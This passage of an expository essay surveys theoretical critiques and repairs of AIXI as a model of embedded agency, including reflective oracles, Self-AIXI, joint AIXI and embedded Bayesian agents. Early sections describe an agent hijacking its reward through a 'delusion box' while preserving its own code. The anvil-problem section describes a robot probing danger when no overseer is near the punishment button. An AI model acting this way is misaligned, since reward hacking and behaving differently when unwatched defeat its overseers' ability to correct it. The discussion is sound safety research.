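Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by "arguments", since most are not theorems with proofs. The argument about the knowledge seeker applies only to an agent that already knows its environment, though they expect a learning agent to behave similarly.

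Hutter's reason for saying "likely no" was the danger of death, which a second version of the model can represent by letting the environment rewrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau study a special case in which the only possible change turns the agent into a simpleton whose box always reports 0. The best reinforcement learner then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code. It keeps using the box and protects itself so that it can continue. It can do both because it fakes only the reward and still receives true information about threats. Unlike a human drug user, it doesn't lose any ability to reason. The danger of death therefore gives AIXI a reason to be careful when it hacks its reward, but no clear reason to abstain.

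Hutter's later work is closer to this view. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, which he wrote with Michael Cohen and Badri Vellambi, refers to AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking" and cites Ring and Orseau for it. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued before them that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

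One remedy is to define the agent's utility function in terms of its model of the world instead of its percepts. Such an agent gains nothing from a false percept that leaves the world unchanged. Bill Hibbard defends this approach in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, but it works only if the model is accurate. Hibbard points out that an agent with an inaccurate model has simpler problems anyway. For example, it may shoot itself in the head while trying to dry its hair because it mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

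### When the environment runs the agent

The agents of 2011 still ran on an infinitely fast computer outside their environment. Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), removed that computer in two steps. They first moved the agent's code and memory into the environment. In each cycle the agent proposes its next version, and the environment returns the version that will run, which may be different. They then had the environment run the code as well, so the agent has only the time and memory the environment provides.

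Separate actions and percepts are no longer necessary, because the environment can write directly into the agent's memory. What remains is a sequence of states of the agent, π₁, π₂ and so on, with the value

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

Here ρ is the probability that the environment produces the next state, u scores the history so far between 0 and 1, and γ sets how much each time step counts. The most intelligent agent is the initial program π₁ with the highest value among programs below some maximum length. Unlike AIXI's formula, this one has no max over each future action, because someone chooses only the first program and the environment determines every later state.

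Orseau and Ring give an example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The agent starts as a square block of cells, and u is 1 while a certain pattern in the block, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart. The best initial block is the one whose heart should last longest, and it may have to detect and avoid gliders in sophisticated ways.

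Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant work on these problems at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment. In MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, they object that the 2012 definition relies on a kind of superintelligent designer who looks at reality from outside and chooses an agent to place in it, while an embedded agent can't step outside the universe to work out how it should think. Orseau and Ring had largely granted that the definition relies on an outside designer, since they write that only whoever defines the initial program exercises "genuine choice".

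In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) accept that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. Wyeth has also argued that if the environment can do anything with an agent's code, good design depends on the details of that environment, and the result may be better described as a tool than as an agent. Both objections seem right to the extent that the 2012 formula ranks programs without explaining how a good one would reason.

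### Why AIXI's hypotheses leave out AIXI

The central argument against AIXI as a model of an embedded agent is short:

1. Each of AIXI's hypotheses is an environment that a program can compute, or at least approximate from below with estimates that only rise.
2. AIXI itself is not computable, as Leike and Hutter proved.
3. Allowing approximation from below doesn't help. If a program could approximate a deterministic agent's action probabilities in this way, one could wait until the estimate for some action passed one half, and that would compute the agent.
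4. So no hypothesis contains an exact copy of AIXI, whether the copy is AIXI itself or a second AIXI.

An agent's prior has a *grain of truth* if it gives positive weight to the true environment, including any other agents in it. AIXI's prior meets this condition in every computable environment, but not when AIXI's percepts depend on the choices of another AIXI. AIXItl has a similar problem because it needs far more computing time per cycle than it allows any program it considers.

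This is proven, but it doesn't show that AIXI would behave badly. The programs in AIXI's mixture receive its actions as input, so they don't have to calculate its next move. AIXI's prediction loss is also bounded even if the mixture doesn't include the true environment. If a hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/1,024, the mixture's total prediction loss can't exceed that hypothesis's loss by more than 10 bits. AIXI therefore predicts almost as well as any computable predictor, even in an incomputable world.

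There is no such guarantee for its actions. MIRI's Demski and Garrabrant note that all existing optimality results for actions assume that the true environment is among the hypotheses. Without that assumption, an agent's beliefs may oscillate forever, or it may be wrong about what causes what. It is unknown whether AIXI would still act well.

### The anvil problem

The best-known example of what critics think could go wrong in practice is the anvil problem, named by Yudkowsky, in which AIXI drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens. AIXI may know a great deal about the hardware of the robot it controls, but its formula assumes that AIXI will still be choosing actions after the anvil lands.

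*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) discusses whether a teacher can train AIXI to be careful, in a dialogue between Bensinger and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. Xia proposes lowering an AIXI robot's reward a little whenever it approaches a danger such as a cliff. Xia argues that Solomonoff induction is extremely good at generalizing, so after learning about eight deadly things the robot should recognize the ninth.

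Bensinger gives three answers. The robot would learn what its teachers consider deadly, which may not include an unfamiliar threat. Small punishments wouldn't stop it from jumping if it suspected a large reward at the bottom of the cliff. And it would notice that punishments come only when someone's hand is near the button, so it might test the cliff when nobody is there. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia then suggests starting the robot in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if its body is destroyed. Bensinger replies that a false belief this important would probably distort the robot's other beliefs, or else the robot would eventually discover that it was false.

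Bensinger also published comments from three anonymous AIXI researchers. One rejects the idea that AIXI can't represent death, because its mixture includes programs that produce a finite number of percepts and then halt or loop forever, and AIXI can treat such an ending as death. The prior probability of dying at time t is about 2^(−K(t)), where K(t) is the length of the shortest description of t. The researcher thinks the right experience could raise this probability close to 1, but says this still needs a formal proof or disproof.

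Another of the researchers sees no real difference between death and an endless black screen with a fixed low reward, which AIXI can consider. Any learner, human or artificial, may not know that an anvil is dangerous before trying it. This researcher also thinks that AIXI's reluctance to explore, which Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors turned into a serious weakness, helps here. A teacher might keep such an agent away from danger indefinitely, although this could be very hard in practice.

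These replies refute the claim that AIXI cannot represent its own end, but they leave open whether it would expect that end in time. Bensinger argues that an agent that has never died has only seen its percepts continue, so the simplest programs that fit its history will predict that they go on. Nobody has proved which side is right. In the discussion below the dialogue, Bensinger concedes that if AIXI starts without a conception of death but eventually arrives at one, his criticism is "very wrong".

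### Learning from a disobedient arm

Hutter always insisted to Wyeth that AIXI would not drop an anvil on itself. He said that humans believed for most of history that they had immaterial souls, and mostly got along fine. The two eventually found that they had been assuming different definitions of what AIXI does after an action it would not have chosen.

Suppose engineers attach electrodes to the robot's hardware, so that when it chooses to raise its right arm, its left arm goes up. Under one definition, AIXI accepts the record of what was done and plans the best way to continue. Wyeth compares this to watching a friend play a video game badly and then taking over the controller. The new player learns nothing about the rules of the game from the friend's mistakes, and AIXI likewise learns nothing about its hardware.

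Under the other definition, AIXI ignores the record and recalculates from its percepts what it would have chosen in each earlier cycle. It works out that it chose the right arm, and its camera shows the left arm going up. It can then learn that something in the world changes its actions. Wyeth proved a theorem about this version. Let f be a computable rule that alters the agent's actions, μ the environment, and μ_f the same environment with the alteration built into it. Then

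$$V^{\,f\circ\pi_{\mathrm{off}}}_{\mu}=V^{\,\pi_{\mathrm{AIXI}}}_{\mu_f}$$

The left side is the expected reward of the recalculating agent when f corrupts its actions. The right side is the expected reward of an undisturbed AIXI that treats the corruption as part of its environment. The two are equal, so the recalculating agent copes with the corruption as well as AIXI copes with any other computable feature of its environment.

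The argument for extending this to the anvil is plausible but informal. If engineers first tamper with the hardware in harmless ways, the agent should learn how physical changes to the hardware affect what its body does. It should then predict that an anvil would interfere permanently, and avoid it. Even Fox's *Anvil Problem*, the wiki entry on the objection, mentions that a redefinition of this kind may solve the problem in practice.

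The theorem covers altered actions but not altered memories, which Bensinger considers just as serious. The agent also never comes to believe that its choices depend on its hardware. A real robot could run only an approximation of AIXI, which might mistake its own earlier errors for tampering once it had more computing power. Wyeth could not prove whether such an agent would learn to seek more computing power. Humans have pain as well as beliefs to protect them, and Wyeth agrees that it seems wise to build something like pain into the robot's rewards.

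### A trading partner who reads the code

Nate Soares of MIRI designed a game in which an agent's code matters as well as its actions. One robot, Rob, carries cargo worth $1, and another, Omega, carries cargo worth $100. Omega will trade only if the first eight registers of Rob's memory contain a simple program that visibly commits Rob to handing over its cargo. The robots play repeatedly, so a learner has time to discover the rules.

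AIXItl can never win the $100 if it runs on Rob's machine, because it controls only the register that holds its output and can't rearrange the registers that hold its program. No amount of training changes this, while a short program written by hand wins easily. Soares's argument applies only to an AIXItl that runs inside the world it acts on, not to one outside the game that writes code for Rob.

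He offers a second game as a more realistic case. If both players cooperate, each gets 2. Rob can get 3 by exploiting Omega, but finding out how takes a long computation that heats up Rob's hardware. Omega can measure the heat and will defect if it rises, which leaves both with 1. Rob should keep the hardware cool and cooperate, but AIXItl can't keep it cool because it runs through a vast number of programs in every cycle.

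The obvious repair is to let AIXItl write to its own program. Soares grants that some variant might be made to work, but says it would be a different agent, to which the results proved about AIXItl would not apply. For the same reason, he thinks AIXI is a poor model for studying self-improvement, which Hutter had expected of his robot. One of the anonymous researchers replies that a chip able to compute incomputable functions needs no upgrades, and that AIXI could still learn to improve the rest of the robot.

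Wyeth replies that nobody could read AIXI's code, because an incomputable agent has none. The objection therefore applies only to particular approximations of AIXI, and a better approximation might choose which computations to run as part of its actions. Wyeth also doubts that humans would do much better. If a doctor offered treatment only to patients whose brain scans showed a certain pattern, a patient could do little more than try to think certain kinds of thoughts. These are good reasons not to treat the first game as a general test of intelligence. The second game is harder to dismiss because every real computer gives off heat, although Wyeth finds that example far-fetched too.

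### An agent bigger than its world

Demski and Garrabrant make the broadest version of the objection in *Embedded Agency* (2019), which contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game that he can hold entirely in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Demski and Garrabrant use AIXI as their model of Alexei, and they call Alexei and AIXI "dualistic" because both stand outside their environments. Emmy can't learn as AIXI does, by eliminating hypotheses, because she is smaller than her world and can't store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it.

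Demski and Garrabrant are willing to use idealizations that nobody can run, but they think AIXI leaves out problems that every embedded agent has to solve. One of these is what it means to choose. AIXI compares actions by feeding each of them into its environment programs. For an embedded agent such as Emmy, her own action is another fact about the world. If she can predict it with certainty, the alternatives have probability zero, and calculating what would follow from one of them means dividing zero by zero.

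Their example is an agent that can take either $5 or $10. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. One such statement is "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". If the agent found a proof of this, it would take the $5. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, since in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of the statement would make it true, and the agent can prove that. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, the statement is then provable. An agent that searches for long enough finds the proof and takes the $5.

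AIXI never makes this mistake, because it treats its next action as a free input rather than something to deduce. Critics object to the separation between AIXI and its environment, but that separation also makes AIXI's choices well defined, so removing it would take more than adding a self-model to the existing formula.

Wyeth accepts that AIXI is a dualist but thinks a small modification may be enough to fix or at least patch the problem. Wyeth also argues that standard training methods for large language models don't address embeddedness either, yet many people expect those models to lead to general intelligence. This is a fair point about practice, but it doesn't provide the theory that Demski and Garrabrant want. In the original title, Wyeth described these replies as rebuttals to nearly all criticisms of AIXI. Wyeth later called that "a drastic overstatement" and now considers many of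 the criticisms roughly correct but not formal enough. Researchers had hardly studied even the most direct repair, in which the agent predicts its own actions along with its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter point out that researchers usually assumed, without proof, that this repair would fail.

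## 2015 to 2026: versions of AIXI that can model themselves

In 2015 researchers at MIRI proposed a different fix, which gives the agent and every program in its hypotheses access to the same hypothetical device. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) uses this device to define reflective AIXI, an agent whose hypotheses can include other agents of its own kind.

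AIXI's predictions depend on what each of its programs will output next, but some of those programs run forever. A device that could determine which programs halt would help, but it would work only for programs that don't use it. A weaker device, which reports the output of any program that halts and gives an arbitrary answer for the rest, would have the same limitation, because a program could query the device for its own output and then return the opposite.

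### Reflective oracles

A reflective oracle accepts questions like this and avoids the contradiction by sometimes answering at random. Each query names a program T (which may flip coins and consult the oracle), an input x and a threshold p. It asks whether T outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. If λ stands for the probability of an output when T uses the oracle O, the oracle must satisfy

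$$\lambda_T^O(1\mid x)>p\;\Rightarrow\;O(T,x,p)=1,\qquad \lambda_T^O(0\mid x)>1-p\;\Rightarrow\;O(T,x,p)=0$$

In all other cases it may answer 0, answer 1 or randomize. These cases arise when the probability is exactly p, or when T might run forever without output.

A program can query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability above 1/2, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, so the answer is wrong. If the oracle always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so that answer is wrong too. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2. The random answer is allowed because this probability is neither above nor below 1/2.

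The same device lets the agent choose its actions. Suppose that under reflective AIXI's mixture, action α is worth 0.7 and action β is worth 0.5. The agent constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.6, asks the oracle whether this is above 1/2, and takes α if the answer is yes. Exact AIXI was so hard to compute because of ties between actions. Here, if the two actions are worth the same, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may pick either, because both are optimal.

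Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) proved in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that this construction works. The optimal agent is itself a program with access to the oracle, so it belongs to the class that other such agents consider. Each agent therefore has a grain of truth, even in a world that contains others as powerful as itself.

### Two agents playing matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If each player tried to simulate the other, the first would simulate the second simulating the first, and so on forever.

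With a reflective oracle, each player can ask directly about the other's choice. Suppose the first player chose heads more than half the time. The second would then strictly prefer tails, so the oracle would have to make it play tails. But then the first player would also prefer tails, contradicting the assumption. The same argument excludes every other uneven choice, so both players must choose heads with probability 1/2. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. *Reflective Oracles* (2015), by Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, proves that such players always play a Nash equilibrium. When a game has several equilibria, the choice of oracle determines which one they play, so the shared oracle also coordinates the players.

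These players know each other's strategies. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) is about players who have to learn them. It shows that if the players know the rules of a repeated game, their play eventually comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, they learn to randomize about evenly. Leike and colleagues had already claimed a similar result, but without a full proof.

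If the players don't know the rules either, a grain of truth isn't enough. Leike and colleagues describe a game in which the first player repeats heads, heads, tails and the second always plays heads. The second player wins only a third of the rounds but could win them all by repeating tails, tails, heads. Dogmatic priors, which make any departure from a fixed policy look disastrous, can keep both players on these strategies forever.

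Leike and colleagues avoid this with Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again. This makes the agent explore enough to learn. If all the agents do this in any computable environment, the probability that each is playing a nearly best response to the others converges to 1.

### A limit-computable oracle

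The 2015 proof that reflective oracles exist gave no way to construct one. Leike and colleagues found a procedure that approximates one ever more closely:

1. List all possible queries. At level k, assign a provisional probability of answering 1 to each of the first k queries, in multiples of 2^(−k).
2. Run the programs in those queries for k steps, and reject the assignment if it already violates the definition.
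3. Extend a surviving assignment to level k + 1, and backtrack if no extension survives.

Each level has finitely many options, so the procedure eventually settles on one at each level, and the sequence of choices converges to a reflective oracle. Reflective AIXI is therefore limit-computable. Wyeth and Hutter note that this is a better result than anyone has proved for exact AIXI, and they consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness.

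Reflective AIXI answers the objection that AIXI can't consider other agents like itself. But it still plans as AIXI does, assuming that it will choose every later action, so the oracle alone does not solve the anvil problem. Fallenstein and colleagues acknowledged that the real world contains no reflective oracles. Real predictors also have to cope with uncertainty about mathematical facts when they predict one another.

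### Self-AIXI and AIQI

In 2023 Elliot Catt, Hutter and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which predicts its own later actions instead of planning them. It keeps one mixture ξ over environments and another, ζ, over policies that it might itself be following. After a history h it takes the action

$$a_t=\arg\max_a\,Q_\xi^\zeta(h,a)$$

Here Q is the reward the agent expects if it takes action a now and then behaves as ζ predicts. The agent therefore maximizes over only the next action. As it learns to predict its improved behavior, its estimates improve too, which can lead to further improvements.

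Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI eventually acts optimally if two assumptions hold. The first is that the agent's mixture of policies includes the one it actually follows. They gave no example of a policy class with this property, but reflective oracles provide one. The second, called off-policy sensibility, concerns the agent's estimates for actions it does not take. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) objects that this second assumption is "inscrutable" and comes close to assuming the conclusion.

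Wyeth illustrates the problem with an agent that wants to reach another island. It swims well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying put is worth 0.5, arriving is worth 1 and drowning is worth 0. If the agent thinks it has only a 40% chance of choosing to swim, it stays ashore and never finds out that it would have swum. AIXI would avoid this problem by planning to jump in and then swim.

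Kim and Lee's *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) removed the second assumption by changing the agent. Their version of Self-AIXI takes a random action with a small probability τ in every cycle. If τ is 0.1 and there are two actions, any particular run of three actions has a chance of at least 1 in 8,000. The agent's overall prediction error shrinks to zero, so its error about any event with a fixed minimum chance must too. Its estimates therefore become accurate even for short departures from its usual policy. Because distant rewards count for little, choosing the action that looks best at each step then brings the agent close to the best overall policy.

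Kim and Lee prove that this agent's value eventually stays within a margin of the best achievable value, where the margin depends on τ. The proof still requires the first assumption. As with BayesExp, exploring can also expose the agent to danger.

Kim and Lee also introduce AIQI, which predicts its rewards directly instead of modeling the environment. It keeps a mixture of hypotheses about how much reward will follow each action, usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward, and occasionally acts at random. It has a similar guarantee if its hypotheses include the correct prediction of its own future rewards. Those rewards depend on its own later choices, so it faces the problem of self-reference even without a model of the environment. AIQI also can't be relied on to learn from another agent's actions, because it may learn what those actions were worth under the other agent's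 policy instead of its own.

Self-AIXI and AIQI show that an agent can replace long-range planning with predictions about itself. Both still need unlimited computation, and Self-AIXI learns about its policy and its environment separately. Wyeth therefore sees Self-AIXI as a model of policy distillation, in which a system learns to imitate the results of its own planning, rather than as a theory of embedded agency.

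### Joint AIXI

Joint AIXI is the direct fix that researchers had assumed would fail. It applies Solomonoff induction to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so each hypothesis must predict both. A hypothesis that correctly predicts the agent's actions gains weight, and the agent can learn about the world from its own behavior.

Joint AIXI's actions may not be computable, and if they aren't, no hypothesis can generate the full history. Wyeth and Hutter therefore studied the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. In their simplest environment, each action is a 0 or a 1, and the next percept copies it. A person would soon see the pattern, but for some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives to the correct percept keeps falling short of 1 by a fixed margin, however long the sequence continues, so the probability it gives to the whole series of correct percepts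 falls to zero.

Ordinary AIXI can't fail in this way. One of its programs copies its input, so the probability of the whole series can never fall below that program's prior weight. In joint AIXI, copying the input is not a complete hypothesis, because the same program also has to produce the actions.

The positive result requires normalization. Some programs stop producing output, so Solomonoff's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, and normalization rescales them to add up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter show that with normalization, joint AIXI learns to predict every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whatever the actions are. Together, the two results imply that the original version loses probability to programs that stop, rather than coming to expect the wrong percept. For example, if it gave 0.6 to the correct bit and 0.001 to the wrong one, normalizing would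 raise the 0.6 to about 0.998. Whether the positive result extends to random environments is an open problem.

Neither theorem shows how joint AIXI would behave when it chooses its own actions. The negative result doesn't prove that it would act badly, because it may never produce the sequences that cause the failure. The positive result covers only the percepts that follow actions joint AIXI takes, so it could still be wrong about what would follow other actions, as the dogmatic agent is. Joint AIXI removes the formal separation between actions and percepts, but nobody knows whether it is a good agent.

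### Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI

Wyeth's *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (July 2025) combines the joint sequence with a reflective oracle. The oracle makes the agent's own policy one of its hypotheses, so the agent's predictions of both actions and percepts converge to the truth along the history it experiences. Like Self-AIXI, the agent looks only one step ahead. It treats each possible action as evidence about its future reward and chooses the one with the highest expected reward, a rule known as evidential decision theory.

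Because the agent predicts its later actions, it can learn that it won't always control them. Wyeth's example is a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly, whereas the new agent could learn from experience that it behaves badly there. Of these proposals, this one most directly answers the objection that the environment can interfere with the agent.

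An agent that doubts its future behavior can also be too cautious, as on the island. Wyeth therefore tried to show that enough self-trust makes the agent nearly optimal. The assumption is

$$\xi\;\ge\;(1-\delta)\,\psi^{\pi_S}$$

Here ψ is the true environment, π_S is the agent's own policy, and ξ is its belief about the whole history. The agent must give weight of at least 1 − δ to the hypothesis that it is following its own decision rule in the true environment. By Wyeth's theorem, a small enough δ brings the agent as close to optimal as one likes in a deterministic environment.

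Wyeth later added a note that the theorem is "currently broken". The problem is that the trusted hypothesis assigns probability zero to actions that the agent would not take, so the agent evaluates such an action using only the remaining δ of its belief. That part may undervalue the action however small δ is. Wyeth suspects that the theorem is false as stated, though a different kind of oracle might repair it.

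The proposal also answers only part of Demski and Garrabrant's worry about an agent that can predict its own choice. The agent never divides by zero, because it gives every finite history a positive probability. But Wyeth leaves open what happens when the probability of an action gets very close to zero.

### Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) develop the joint approach into a theory of how such agents interact. Most of them work at Google, and Hutter is a co-author. They define a universe as the agent's policy combined with its environment, including any other agents. An embedded Bayesian agent keeps a mixture over universes, updates it on its own actions as well as its percepts, and uses its predictions to choose actions. In the universal version, the mixture includes every computable universe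 and gives simpler ones more weight. Reflective oracles again provide the grain of truth.

Such an agent's action can be evidence about what others will do. Its preference for simplicity strengthens this connection, because one short description can cover several similar agents. If a program for one agent takes 1,000 bits, a program for two copies takes only a new short instruction on top of that, while two unrelated agents may take 2,000 bits. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the universal prior always creates some dependence between the agent's policy and its environment.

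This changes the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Let q_C be the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent cooperates, and q_D the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent defects. Then

$$\text{cooperating is worth }3q_C,\qquad\text{defecting is worth }1+3q_D$$

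If the players' choices are unrelated, q_C equals q_D and defecting is always better by 1. If the agent knows that it faces an exact copy of itself, q_C is 1 and q_D is 0, so cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1. With these payoffs, the agent cooperates whenever q_C exceeds q_D by more than 1/3, so the players need to be similar but don't have to be identical.

A Nash equilibrium can't capture this reasoning, because it holds the other player's strategy fixed. Meulemans and colleagues define two alternatives. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent does the best it can according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices relate to other agents' choices. In an *embedded equilibrium*, each agent does the best it can given the true similarities between the agents. They prove that embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth converge to approximate subjective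 embedded equilibria.

This convergence doesn't guarantee cooperation. An agent that always defects may have mistaken beliefs about what would happen if it cooperated, and its experience may never correct them. The argument for cooperation also depends on evidential decision theory, which is disputed. Causal decision theory, the more orthodox view, recommends defecting even against a copy, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. Meulemans and colleagues have a good answer to the objection that AIXI can't model itself among similar agents, but their account of rational choice is more controversial than AIXI's.

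### What unlimited computation leaves out

None of these repairs explains how an agent should use limited computing power. An agent with unlimited computation has no need for a calculator or scratch paper, so a theory of that agent can't be used to work out when an agent with limited computation should use them. Wyeth used to hope that the theory of AIXI could address this directly but no longer does, although studying approximations might help. In Wyeth's view, a full solution would be something like an optimal program for every physical machine.

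The phrase "an embedded agent with unlimited computation" may not have a single meaning. Any agent inside a world with limited computation is limited too. One could imagine giving both the agent and the world more and more computation, but Wyeth points out that the result may depend on how fast the agent's computation grows compared with the world's.

Self-modification is only partly solved for the same reason. Self-reflective AIXI can learn that radiation corrupts its actions, but that differs from deciding to rewrite its own program to think faster or better. Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how reflective AIXI would treat repeated self-improvement, because its computation is already unlimited. The later agents that rely on reflective oracles have the same problem.

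### AIXI and current AI systems

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, still treat AIXI as the best-understood theoretical limit of machine intelligence. Their report comes mainly from Google DeepMind, and Hutter, Legg, Orseau and Wyeth helped write it, so it is not an outside assessment. They acknowledge that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, and compare it to thermodynamics, which doesn't provide a recipe for building an engine. They also say that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems meant to be useful in this one.

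They credit Meulemans and colleagues with addressing two of AIXI's problems, that it can't consider itself part of the environment and can't consider other AIXI agents. The credit seems fair for the agent's hypotheses, but not for limited computation. They are also generous in saying that AIXI automatically handles the trade-off between exploring and collecting reward, since it may stop exploring before it finds the best action.

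Genewein and colleagues see a resemblance between AIXI's combination of prediction and planning and current AI systems. Developers train large language models to predict the next piece of text, with a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next. A predictor with a low total penalty can compress the data well, so Genewein and colleagues regard this training as a limited approximation of universal compression. Following AIXI would then mean adding explicit planning, including search while the system works on a task. Self-AIXI and AIQI strengthen the comparison because they show that a good enough predictor can replace most of the explicit planning.

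A large neural network can learn far more than the small context trees of MC-AIXI-CTW, but no theorem shows that training brings it close to the universal mixture. Genewein and colleagues say their arguments are neither complete nor conclusive, and they list continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning as weaknesses of current systems. They also leave open how much of the planning part of the recipe comes from the software that turns models into agents, and how much models learn on their own through reinforcement learning.
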